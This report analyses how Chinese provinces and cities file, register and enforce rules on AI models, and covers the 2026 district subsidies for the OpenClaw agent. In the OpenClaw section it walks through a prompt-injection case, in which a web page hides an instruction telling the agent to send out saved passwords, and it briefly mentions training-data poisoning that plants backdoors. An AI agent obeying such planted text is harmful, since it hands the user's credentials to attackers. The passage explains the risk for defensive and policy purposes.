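Help for applicants may explain much of the improvement. Many applicants are small companies without compliance staff, and Beijing's cyberspace office says its public talks and workshops have reached more than 1,800 companies. The city would also gain little by forwarding models that the CAC then rejects, since they would not add to its total.

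The central government also asked for faster filing. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' costs. Beijing's municipal leaders could therefore please both their superiors and their companies.

Faster filing does not seem to have attracted companies from other provinces. Beijing had 216 filed models at the end of February 2026, or 27% of the national total, and its share was slightly lower in October. Other provinces may have sped up too, or companies may file where they already have offices.

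Leniency would have more effect on registration, because the CAC does not review a province's decision. Beijing had registered 195 applications by July 2026. In November it announced another 106 at once, according to a list of recent headlines on Yicai. The announcement followed Li's plan to assess the service stations partly on registrations, but there is no evidence that the stations handled the new batch, and registrations were rising across the country anyway.

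### Models and updates that bypass filing

Filing now covers chatbots that imitate human companions and some models that run on phones. The registry lists families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, and Qwen and Kimi each have one entry for their many versions. In September and October 2026 the CAC reported a change to the details of only one filed service, although developers release new versions frequently. The national standard suggests that developers retest their models after an update, but leaves the testing to them.

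Filing speed matters less for frontier developers than for new companies. Zhipu and MiniMax filed their first models almost a year before other start-ups, and most other frontier developers entered the registry in 2024. When a registered company releases a far more capable version of its model, the provincial office may never formally test it. Bit Wise's interviews suggest that officials keep in touch with companies after launch, as they do with social media platforms, so they could still raise concerns informally.

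Because the measures exempt research and internal use, a developer's own engineers can use a powerful model for months before any official has access to it. The filing requirement also doesn't cover services offered only abroad, and some companies may launch there first while they wait for approval at home. The rules are less clear for products sold only to businesses. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials sometimes require filing for these too.

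Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fall largely outside the system unless someone offers them as a service. The national standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interface for users or programmers. Publishing a downloadable file does not meet that definition, so a research institute could release a model's weights without filing. Zhu and Lü write that a company that installs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the mainland public generally has to file it.

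The duty to file depends on who runs the service and where. A Chinese company that builds a chatbot on the downloaded model has to apply to its provincial office, but a foreign user who removes the model's safety training and runs it at home does not. By the time the first Chinese company applies to file the model, people around the world may already have copies that neither the province nor the CAC can recall.

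## Are central safety rules enforced less strictly where AI companies matter most?

Nobody has shown that local offices go easier on AI developers that their cities have invested in. The penalties that local offices report fall mostly on small services, while central bodies started the best-known cases against large developers. This could be because cities protect their most valuable companies, or because large developers break fewer rules or correct their mistakes as soon as an official calls.

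### What favouritism would look like

A city that owns shares in a developer loses money if a penalty delays a product or drives customers away, and its leaders may lose a success they hoped to show their superiors. The hypothesis is that such a city will punish the developer less than it would another company for the same violation. Beijing has invested in Zhipu and Moonshot, and Shanghai in StepFun, so each city's cyberspace office supervises at least one frontier developer that the city partly owns.

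If local officials enforce central safety rules less strictly where AI companies matter most, central bodies should start most of the cases against those companies, because local officials would be reluctant to do so. Leniency should also be greatest where the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is least likely to notice it. But it would be hard to detect, because an official can settle a problem in a private meeting or decide not to look for one, and neither leaves a public record.

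### Whom local offices punish

Shanghai has published the most detailed figures. In spring 2025 its cyberspace office joined a national campaign against AI misuse, which targeted tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered services. According to the technology news site TechNode, the campaign in Shanghai removed more than 820,000 posts, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and took down about 2,700 AI agents. Only three services faced penalties for not meeting registration requirements. They were outside the group that officials had already checked, which then consisted of 82 large models and 87 applications that had completed filing or registration in the city.

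In November 2025 the office had local app stores remove 54 apps and penalised three websites that refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). These websites may be the same three services.

Cases elsewhere involve even more obscure companies. In December 2025 Chongqing's internet regulator announced penalties against an AI platform in the city's Rongchang district. The operator had no proper content-moderation system, and its chatbot had produced prohibited material. The regulator gave it a deadline to fix the problems and formally warned the staff responsible (MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content*, 2025). In a half-yearly update, Chongqing regulators also reported penalties against four AI providers (MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers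 for illegal generative services, content violations*). In Jiangsu, regulators summoned a company that had not complied with registration requirements (MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens*).

Some local penalties help a city's own developers. Digital Watch's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access* reports that local authorities penalised several website operators for offering generative AI services such as ChatGPT without authorisation. Enforcing this rule keeps out a foreign competitor, so a city that wants its own chatbot companies to grow has an extra reason to enforce it strictly.

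None of the seven frontier developers is named in these local cases. That is unsurprising for Chongqing and Jiangsu, where none of them is based. MiniMax and StepFun are based in Shanghai, and their absence from its cases could mean that the city favours them or that they followed the rules.

When fines appear at all, they are small. In February 2026 the national market regulator publicised a fine of 62,692.7 yuan against a Shanghai company, Entropy Cloud, for deceptive marketing of AI services (Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62'692.7 fine*). The fine is about equal to what Zhipu spent on computing every 15 minutes in the first half of 2025.

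### Millions of deleted posts

Shanghai's 2026 figures are much larger. Between 13 May and 26 June, the city's regulator directed 17 major platforms to review themselves, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). The table compares Shanghai's reports with the national totals in two other MLex articles, *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) and *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). Most of the figures are minimums, and the periods they cover do not match exactly.

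| Reported total | Shanghai | China | Shanghai's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed, 2025 | 820,000 | 960,000 | 85% |
| Accounts penalised, 2025 | 1,400 | 3,700 | 38% |
| AI agents (Shanghai) or all AI products (China), 2025 | 2,700 | 3,500 | 77% |
| Posts removed or blocked, 2026 | 4.87 million | 6 million | 81% |
| Accounts shut down, 2026 | 18,000 | 26,000 | 69% |
| AI agents (Shanghai) or all AI products (China), 2026 | 14,000 | 14,000 | About 100% |

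The last row can hardly be right as it stands, because it would leave almost no removals for the other 30 provincial-level governments. The CAC and Shanghai probably counted different things. Even so, Shanghai seems to account for a large part of national enforcement, which does not fit the simple explanation that cities with valuable AI companies ignore violations.

Most of this effort, however, does not affect the companies that train models. Users posted much of the material on platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, and many of the "agents" are chatbot characters with their own picture and profile. StepFun and MiniMax lose little or nothing when these are deleted. Deletions are also easy to count and report to superiors. An office can therefore look strict by having platforms delete millions of posts, without confronting any developer.

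The second phase of the 2026 campaign did reach one large developer. By late July, platforms in Shanghai had removed another 1.74 million posts, and authorities had told Alibaba's Qwen, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to protect minors better during the summer holidays (MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026)). But Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, so this is weak evidence about how Shanghai treats its own developers.

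### Cases that the centre started

Enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). In the most prominent case, the CAC announced in April that three ByteDance apps had failed to label AI-generated content properly. They were the video editor CapCut, the AI companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Dreamina. TechNode reports that the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules, then told local regulators to act. Local offices can therefore still end up handling cases that the centre starts, but they have less room to be lenient once the CAC has publicly named the company.

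Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists the penalties as inquiries, correction orders and warnings, plus unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. Neither account mentions a fine. Formally, ByteDance received much the same treatment as the chatbot operator in Rongchang, although a warning matters less to a company with ByteDance's revenue.

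The central rule is itself mild, so these mild penalties don't prove local leniency. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 of the Interim Measures provides for warnings, public criticism and correction orders. Regulators can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the violation is serious, but the article does not provide for fines. Local offices do impose fines under other laws. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports a case, publicised by the CAC in September 2026, in which Chongqing's cyberspace authority fined a property company for collecting more than 5,000 pieces of customers' facial data without proper consent.

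Another central action, in May 2025, allows a small comparison. The National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 apps that had collected more personal data than users had authorised or than their services needed, including Zhipu's chatbot and Moonshot's Kimi (OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025)). At the time, Beijing's AI fund owned part of Zhipu but had no known stake in Moonshot. The city's investment therefore did not keep Zhipu off the list, but nobody outside the government knows whether the city's own office had noticed either problem earlier and kept quiet.

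Central regulators also have reasons to treat successful developers well. The CAC presented Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as examples of good practice when it published results for the first phase of its 2026 campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* for July 2026. A local office that leaves alone a company the CAC has praised may simply be following the CAC's lead.

### Why small services get caught

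Small services may account for most of the local cases because they break the most basic rules. Someone who puts a chatbot online over a weekend may never have heard of registration, while a frontier developer has lawyers, files its model and knows the officials who reviewed it. The websites that Shanghai penalised in November 2025 had also refused to change, which a large company with a business to protect would rarely do.

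Large developers can make major concessions without receiving any formal penalty. New rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid companies to design services that encourage emotional dependence or replace real social contact. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that both companies told users that features for building and chatting with custom AI characters would shut down that day. Losing a popular feature probably hurts a company more than a warning does, but it would not appear in any list of punishments.

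The CAC said in September 2026 that the operators of Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output. Beijing directed platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, while Shanghai pushed them to conduct internal audits (Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026)). An internal audit gives a company the chance to fix a problem before officials find it. If small companies don't get the same chance, this is a favour to large ones rather than sensible regulation.

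### Local laws that excuse minor violations

Article 65 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) allows city departments to list minor illegal acts in AI development that will receive no administrative penalty. Officials are to criticise, advise or meet the offender instead. China Daily (2022) reported that this tolerance was meant to encourage scientific exploration and innovation. Article 33 of the same law encourages state-owned capital to invest in AI and directs the city to set up an AI fund, so the city may be an investor in companies whose minor offences it can excuse.

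The clause is limited because it permits a list without containing one, and any list must comply with national law. China's Administrative Penalty Law already exempts minor violations from penalties if they cause no harm and the offender promptly corrects them. Article 67 of Shanghai's regulations forbids products that endanger state or public security, violate privacy or discriminate against users, and a company could hardly describe a serious breach of those bans as minor.

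Shanghai also used such lists long before it had language-model companies to protect. Zhou (2019), in *Exemptions from fines improve business environment in Shanghai*, reports that the city had excused more than 600 violations under a general list of 34 minor market offences. Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui now share leniency rules for market regulation, which take into account whether an offender cooperates with investigators and volunteers evidence (Yicai Global's *China's Yangtze River Delta Region Updates Leniency Rules to Boost Business Environment*). A developer with a legal department can do both more easily, so these rules can lead to lighter treatment for large companies even if officials don't favour them.

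Shenzhen adopted its own law on 30 August 2022, three weeks before Shanghai (Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022)). Both cities sort AI products by risk. High-risk products need an assessment before launch, while others need only disclosure before launch and monitoring afterwards. Angela Huyue Zhang, who compares the two laws, points out that neither explains how to decide which products are high-risk. She mentions no list of excused offences in Shenzhen's law, but she doesn't discuss Shanghai's list either, so this is weak evidence that Shenzhen has none. Developers in either city gain more from the undefined risk categories than from any pardon for minor offences, because a city can avoid assessing a product by not classifying it as high-risk.

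The law firm Morrison Foerster regards local AI regulations as "essentially strategic papers and action plans". If so, their clauses are better evidence of what local leaders want than of how local officials treat a particular company.

### Does the whole state prefer leniency?

Zhang's early 2024 argument that enforcement is lenient is mainly about the central government. She argues that Chinese agencies and courts read new laws as signals of what the leadership wants. The Interim Measures list many duties but often repeat existing law without making it more precise. For example, they forbid developers to infringe intellectual property when training models but do not define infringement. Officials and judges could see from this vagueness, and from the softening of the draft, that the leadership wanted the industry to grow, and they acted accordingly.

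As evidence, Zhang notes that eleven companies received permission to launch public services just two weeks after the measures took effect. She also cites a November 2023 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court that a picture made with an AI image generator could have copyright protection. The presiding judge said such protection would encourage people to use AI creatively. At the time of writing, Zhang knew of no case in which regulators had used the new laws to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an AI-related infringement. She thinks the requirements for risk assessment and ethics review in local laws are often "superficial formalities" because they give too little detail on how to implement them.

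Part of this evidence is now out of date. Chongqing's regulator applied the Interim Measures to the Rongchang platform in 2025, and the CAC applied them to ByteDance's apps in 2026. Her explanation could still be right, because the penalties in both cases were light.

The usual reply is that China polices political content strictly, no matter who owns the company. In April 2018 authorities had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over inappropriate content and required its owner, ByteDance, to bring its content into line with socialist values. ByteDance was already one of China's most successful technology companies. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) adds that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of AI systems. When developers build these limits into their models, officials have less to punish later.

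Zhang would agree with much of this reply. She says that China regulates AI mainly because it fears losing control over public debate, and that the new laws concentrate on controlling content. She argues that the state is lenient about other harms. The remaining disagreement is about how much the strictness about content extends to fraud, privacy, discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 suggest that some of it does, since they covered impersonation, sexual images and harm to minors as well as politics. But most of these harms still appear in what a model or its users publish.

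Zhang's argument makes the hypothesis about cities harder to test. If the central leadership wants light enforcement, an office that is easy on its local developer is obeying its superiors, so lenient treatment of AI companies in general is not evidence of local favouritism. To detect favouritism, researchers would have to show that, under the same central policy, an office treats companies in which its city has a stake differently from other companies. Zhang also warns that central policy can change abruptly, as it did when regulators turned on large technology companies between 2020 and 2022.

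### What a good test looks like

The best study of selective enforcement in China, *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020), is about river pollution. It relies on the fact that a monitoring station detects only pollution that enters the river upstream. A factory one kilometre above the station worsens the reading, but an identical factory one kilometre below it does not.

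From 2003 the central government set water-quality targets for these stations and used the readings to help decide which local officials to promote. An official who cared about promotion rather than clean water would put pressure on the factory upstream and leave the other alone, instead of treating both alike.

He and colleagues compared polluting firms just upstream and just downstream of stations between 2000 and 2007. The upstream firms released over 57% less organic pollution, but their productivity, meaning how much they produced from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials, was more than 24% lower. This was because they had to buy equipment that cleaned their waste water but did not increase their output.

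The gap did not arise because officials had put the stations downstream of clean factories, or because dirty firms had moved downstream of the stations to escape inspection, He and colleagues found. Engineers had chosen most station sites for reasons such as river depth and speed, before the readings affected anyone's career. Firms in non-polluting industries showed no gap. Among polluting firms, the gap appeared only after 2003, and it came mainly from cities whose leaders still had a realistic chance of promotion. Upstream firms paid higher pollution fees than downstream firms, although they polluted less.

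The gap was also especially large around automated stations, whose readings are harder to falsify. Where staff took the readings by hand, officials apparently found it easier to meet their targets by falsifying the readings than by cleaning up the river.

In the study, local officials imposed heavy costs on their own factories once their superiors could measure the result, which contradicts the idea that they always protect local business. They did far less a few kilometres away, where pollution was just as harmful but did not affect the reading. Applied to AI, this suggests that local offices will be strict with their own developers about forbidden content, which the CAC tests and counts, and lenient about dangers that nobody measures.

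The comparison with factories may not hold. The cyberspace offices answer to Party committees, and there is no evidence yet that AI test results affect anyone's promotion. Unlike a factory, an AI developer can also move its headquarters to another city if officials become too demanding.

### How to test AI enforcement

Lists of penalties cannot show whether enforcement is less strict where AI companies matter most, because they leave out companies that broke the rules but were not punished. Suppose a city has invested in the owners of 200 of its 1,000 AI apps. Twenty of these city-backed apps and 160 of the other 800 fail to label AI-generated images. The local office punishes one of the 20 city-backed apps and 16 of the 160 others.

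| | City-backed apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| All apps | 200 | 800 |
| Apps that break the rule | 20 | 160 |
| Apps punished | 1 | 16 |
| Punished, as a share of all apps | 0.5% | 2% |
| Punished, as a share of apps that break the rule | 5% | 10% |

City-backed apps are penalised a quarter as often as other apps, but they also break the rule half as often. Among apps that break the rule, city-backed ones are therefore half as likely to be penalised, and only this difference could be favouritism.

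Labelling suits a study because researchers can check compliance without the regulator's help. They could generate the same set of images with several hundred apps, record which ones carry the required labels and repeat the test every few months. The researchers would then need to know which companies received a penalty, a warning or a private summons, and which body started each case. Company ownership records, like those Beraja, Peng and colleagues used to trace government investment, would identify the city-backed firms.

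The most convincing comparison would follow a company before and after its home city bought shares in it. If the local office punished the company's labelling failures less often after the purchase, but treated similar companies as before, favouritism would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would still have to check that the company had not started correcting its mistakes faster.

Frontier developers alone are too few for such a study. In Shanghai, the same office supervises StepFun, in which the city has a known stake, and MiniMax, in which it has no known major stake. A clear difference in how the office handled the same violation at the two companies would be useful to know about, but it would be only one comparison. The larger group of filed models is more promising, with 137 in Shanghai alone, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission.

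Political content would need a similar study. Researchers could put the same forbidden questions to filed models from different provinces and compare the answers. If models from provinces with valuable AI companies gave as few forbidden answers as models from elsewhere, that would strengthen the reply to Zhang.

Local governments could still manipulate measurements taken by outsiders. In 2016 the central government moved air-quality data collection from cities to third-party operators, after concerns that local governments were manipulating the figures, for example by spraying water near monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines whether cities can compromise these operators. A city could also compromise a testing laboratory that depends on it for contracts or office space.

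### Does any local body enforce rules on frontier risk?

No local office is reported to have punished a developer because its model could cause severe harm. The reported penalties are for forbidden content, missing labels, unregistered services, misuse of personal data and misleading advertising. This is mostly because the central government has given local offices little to enforce on severe harm. TC260's risk framework is not mandatory, and its ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 have no statutory force. Since no rule requires capability tests, the lack of penalties for skipping them is not evidence of lax local enforcement.

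The closest example in the CAC's campaign is a measure MiniMax took itself. In July 2026, the CAC listed MiniMax's detection and blocking of attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software as a good practice. The measure addresses a frontier risk, but blocking suspicious requests does not show how capable the model is, and there is no sign that Shanghai's office required the measure or checked how well it works.

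Zhejiang's cyberspace office, which supervises DeepSeek and Alibaba, went somewhat further than deleting posts. It organised corrections to models' content screening, training-data security and exposure to data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. Poisoning can give a model a hidden backdoor, so this work could reduce some serious risks. Merits & Tree's summary doesn't name any company that had to make changes.

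Shanghai's 2022 regulations contain several provisions that the city could use to enforce AI safety. They call for a compliance review of high-risk products and ban products that endanger state or public security, a ban that might cover a model that helps people attack a power grid. They also created an expert ethics committee to assess AI's potential risks to life, health and public safety, but the committee is advisory and has no stated power to stop a release. Developers whose models affect the public interest are only "encouraged" to submit evaluation reports, which go to the industry department, whose main job is to help the industry grow.

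Hangzhou may add another such law. In July 2026 it published a draft AI promotion regulation that would set up systems for assessing AI safety risks and responding to emergencies. If the regulation also required tests of dangerous capabilities before release, it would apply to both DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the draft's main purpose is to promote the industry, and the same city government would have to decide whether to delay the release of a model from a company that had made Hangzhou famous.

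## What happened when districts subsidised OpenClaw while central agencies warned about it?

In March 2026 several Chinese districts and cities offered subsidies for OpenClaw, an AI agent that central agencies had been warning about since February. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions.) The warnings were advice, and no central agency is known to have told the districts to stop. Central ministries later endorsed the broader aim of the subsidies, but it is unclear whether the districts ever paid out any of the OpenClaw subsidies.

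### Why OpenClaw was a security risk

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as open-source software, which anyone can download and change. According to *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026), the user connects OpenClaw to a separate model from an AI company. OpenClaw then breaks a goal into smaller tasks, links the model to email, calendars and other programs, and keeps a record of what it has done. Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster" because its logo is a red lobster.

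To do this work, the agent needs permission to read files, open a browser and run programs. Suppose a shop owner asks her agent to compare suppliers' prices, and one supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the computer's saved passwords to an outside address. The model receives both the owner's request and the web page as text, and it may follow the hidden instruction. A chatbot that made this mistake could only write a bad answer, but an agent with access to the passwords can send them.

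China's national computer emergency team listed this kind of attack among several dangers, according to Liao and Chen (2026) in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*. Some plug-ins for OpenClaw steal passwords. The agent can misunderstand a request and delete important emails. Its default settings are weak, so an attacker who gets in can easily take over the whole system. Most of these risks depend on how the owner sets up the agent. An agent that runs on a separate computer with no passwords or private files can do far less damage.

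### From the first alert to the subsidies

The MIIT issued the first known central alert on 5 February. It had found OpenClaw installations whose default or poorly chosen settings left them open to cyberattacks and leaks, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). Around the start of March, an account affiliated with the state secrets administration urged government agencies to be extremely cautious with OpenClaw.

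On Friday 6 March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw for them. The next day, the city's Longgang district published draft subsidies, soon known as the "Lobster 10". Xinhua posted an introduction to OpenClaw with a risk warning on 8 March. The high-tech zone in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, published its own draft subsidies on 9 March.

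The emergency team issued its alert on 10 March. The same day, Hefei's high-tech zone and Longhua, another Shenzhen district, announced draft support measures. On 11 March the MIIT's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for users, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The advice included installing official updates, limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and giving it only the permissions it needs. By then Changshu, a small city in Jiangsu, and two districts of Nanjing had also announced support.

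Government agencies and state-owned companies faced stricter limits. According to Gordon, Bloomberg reported on 11 March that they had received warnings not to install OpenClaw on work devices. Bank employees told Liao and Chen that their banks' internal networks strictly restricted such agents, though it is unclear whether a regulator required this.

The district government of Futian, also in Shenzhen, was already using a version of OpenClaw to check applicants' documents and sort complaints from the public. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reported that it launched over the weekend of 7 and 8 March. The chief scientist of the company that built it said it ran within the government's external network and used existing cloud security. That is safer than letting officials install the software on their own laptops, but it was still bold so soon after the advice to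 be extremely cautious.

### What the districts offered

The table covers the five best-documented drafts. Most details come from Xinhua's *Localities Announce They Are "Raising Lobsters"* (2026), which compiles the local announcements.

| Place and date of draft | Main offers (yuan) | Main conditions | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, 7 March | Up to 2 million for developers; 40% of a company's spending on OpenClaw agents, up to 2 million a year; up to 10 million in share purchases | Developers contribute key code, publish add-ons or build uses for robots; share purchases are for early-stage one-person companies | None |
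| Wuxi high-tech zone, 9 March | Up to 5 million for technical advances; up to 1 million for platforms that install OpenClaw free | Advances in areas such as robots and factory inspection | Certification for Chinese technology; minimum permissions, no access to sensitive folders and regular attack drills on cloud platforms |
| Hefei high-tech zone, 10 March | Up to 10 million in compute vouchers, 1 million in data vouchers and 2 million in model vouchers | OpenClaw and similar projects | None reported |
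| Longhua, 10 March | Up to 20 million | Key AI agent projects | None reported |
| Changshu, by 11 March | Up to 3 million for platforms that install OpenClaw and train users; up to 6 million for one-person companies | The 6 million is for projects chosen for official talent programmes | Support for firms that certify the security of add-ons |

The Hefei voucher figures come from China Securities Journal (2026). In *China's OpenClaw push*, Yuqi Cheng (2026), an analyst at the consultancy Sinolytics, instead describes 10 million yuan as the limit for the whole package, including share purchases.

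Other places offered smaller grants or money through funds. Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district set up a 50 million yuan fund and offered 100 living spaces. An AI park in Changzhou, Jiangsu, created a 100 million yuan fund for one-person companies and lobster-raisers. Nanjing's Qixia district offered free installation, free computing and help with fees for using Chinese models, according to GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026).

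News reports made Longgang's offer for OpenClaw sound larger than it was. The Longgang district government's *Measures to Support the Development of OpenClaw & OPC* (2026) offers up to 10 million yuan as an investment in return for shares, which Gordon describes as grants. "OPC" means a one-person company, whose founder uses AI to do work that would normally need a team. Only four of the ten measures mention OpenClaw, and none of the four offers a company more than 2 million yuan a year. The larger sums are for one-person companies, the buildings that house them and demonstration projects for AI in general.

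Longgang seems to have added a fashionable product to a policy it was already preparing. It describes its draft as implementing the national "AI+" drive and Shenzhen's plan for one-person companies. Shenzhen's plan took effect on 1 January and calls for more than ten communities of such companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Caixin's *China Bets on AI One-Person Companies to Boost Employment* (2026) reports that Beijing's Haidian district had published a similar service plan in December 2025.

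The drafts differed most on security. Under Longgang's, a company that spent 5 million yuan on OpenClaw agents could get 2 million back, however much data it let them access. The draft's only precaution of this kind was to remove sensitive details from the public data Longgang offered developers. Wuxi's draft, which came out two days before the MIIT's database advised users to limit the agents' permissions, would have required cloud platforms to do so. It shows that a district could promote OpenClaw and still take the known risks seriously.

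But Wuxi's terms had gaps. The limits on permissions applied to cloud platforms, so they would not have protected someone who installed OpenClaw on a home computer. The certification covered supply chain risks and compatibility with Chinese technology, so a certified system could still follow a hidden instruction on a web page.

### What became of the drafts

Longgang left the start date of its measures blank, and no adopted version has surfaced. The outcome of the consultations in Wuxi, Hefei and Changshu is also unclear. No district is known to have paid a subsidy under these drafts, and no official is known to have been punished for proposing one.

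The budget papers are inconclusive. As of April, Longgang's list of special funds for 2026 had no entry for OpenClaw or one-person companies, but it included an AI industry fund that lowers companies' costs for computing, data and models. The district could have paid for some of the promised support from that fund without adopting the draft.

Support for one-person companies (OPCs) continued and spread, and OpenClaw became one part of it. On 16 March Guangdong's planning agency issued a provincial action plan for OPCs, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). On 25 March Shanghai's Lin-gang area formally adopted its own measures for a "super individual" economy, which aim to attract 1,000 such companies by 2028. In Shenzhen's Qianhai zone, the Qianhai Authority's *Supporting Measures for the Qianhai OPC Community* offered OPC founders an AI platform with OpenClaw built in and a free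 trial of up to three months.

On 18 June seven central ministries, including the MIIT, which had issued the February alert, called for faster development of AI one-person companies, according to Securities Daily's *New Policies Back AI One-Person Companies* (2026). By May, 65 cities already had 426 communities for such companies, according to a Fudan University count reported in Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026).

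Interest in OpenClaw faded. Zimubang's *The Father of the Lobster Is Trapped in the Lobster* (2026) reports that the project gained an average of 5,900 stars (user bookmarks) a day in February and March on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In late August it gained about 800 a week, or 2% of the earlier rate. Weekly downloads peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and later fell back to their level before the craze. In September Tencent announced that it would close QClaw, its OpenClaw product for ordinary users, on 24 December.

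Those figures are for users worldwide, so they do not show that the Chinese warnings worked. Ifeng's *Tencent's QClaw to Shut Down* (2026) gives several other reasons for the decline. The agent often failed when a web page or document changed its format, and many people spent more time fixing it than the work would have taken by hand. Security worries also put users off. Companies moved their engineers to products for businesses, which were more likely to pay.

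The subsidies are very unlikely to have caused the boom either. Crowds were queuing at Tencent before Longgang published its draft, and downloads peaked about a week after it, too soon for applicants to have received money under a draft policy. The publicity may have encouraged a few more people to try the software. Chinese model developers gained from the boom because OpenClaw agents need a model to run on. Gordon reports that MiniMax's shares rose by 27.4% in the week of the drafts, but investors may have been reacting to a worldwide surge in demand as well as to a few district subsidies.

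Longgang intended its measures to last three years, but the peak of the OpenClaw craze lasted about two months. If the district had adopted the draft quickly, it would have been committed to subsidising the product after many users had abandoned it. Publishing the draft required almost no money and immediately brought Longgang national attention.

### Defiance or tolerated experiment?

Some reporters at the time saw a conflict between Shenzhen and the central government, as in The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. The timing supports this view. Longgang had 30 days after the MIIT's alert to add a security condition but did not, and Longhua and Hefei announced their drafts on the day of the emergency team's alert.

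Longgang could pay a start-up to use OpenClaw without defying any known instruction from a central agency. The public alerts contained advice on using the software more safely, but no instruction to local governments not to subsidise it. The reported limits on work devices covered government agencies and state-owned companies, while the subsidies were mainly for private companies and developers.

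National bodies also sent mixed signals. On the day the MIIT's database published its advice, the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw, according to Caixin. A district official who saw both announcements could reasonably conclude that the central government wanted people to use the agent carefully rather than avoid it.

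The ministries' support for one-person companies in June is the best evidence that the central government tolerated the experiment. It shows that the MIIT did not object to the broader policy behind Longgang's draft, but not that anyone in the central government had approved or even discussed the OpenClaw subsidies in March. Officials may have decided to let the districts experiment and watch the results, or the security and industry agencies may have acted separately, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

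Shanghai promoted OpenClaw through a developer competition with prizes, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Its Lin-gang area later ran a contest that gave every entrant an OpenClaw agent, with registration from 29 April, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang launches global OPC AI challenge*. Yuqi Cheng's description of Beijing and Shanghai as "boundary-setters rather than promoters" therefore fits Shanghai poorly, although Cheng notes that neither city offered subsidies specifically for OpenClaw.

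By July, districts in Beijing were offering money for one-person companies. Beijing News reported that Dongcheng proposed to pay half of their computing and model costs, up to 1 million yuan, and allowed only seven days for public comment. A founder there could presumably have used the money to run OpenClaw. Beijing and Shanghai therefore avoided tying subsidies to one risky product but still joined the wider competition. They also needed a fashionable product less to attract attention, since most frontier developers are already based there.

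Yuqi Cheng also argues that districts now compete on how many agents they run and how much computing those agents use, rather than on how many companies and workers they attract. Longgang's draft partly fits this because its subsidies rise with a company's spending on agents. But Lin-gang's targets are for companies, entrepreneurs, communities and demonstration projects, and Shenzhen's plan also counts communities. If districts did compete on the number of running agents, security terms like Wuxi's would matter more, because a badly configured agent would improve a district's figures as much as a safe one.

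## Can the central government restrain its cities?

The central government can restrain local governments when they need permission before they act. Since 2025, it has made starting investment funds much harder for counties. It has been less successful at stopping local leaders from choosing the same industries, partly because its own rules still reward investment in AI. No published central measure rewards officials for reducing risks from frontier AI.

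### Xi's question about AI in every province

In July 2025, Xi Jinping told a central conference on cities that local leaders always proposed the same few projects: AI, computing power and new energy vehicles (mostly electric cars). "Should every province in the country really be developing in these directions?" he asked, according to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025). People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, put the question on its front page. Xi also warned against short-sighted investment aimed at quick results, according to *Xi Jinping Unusually Criticized Local Governments* (Chinascope, 2025).

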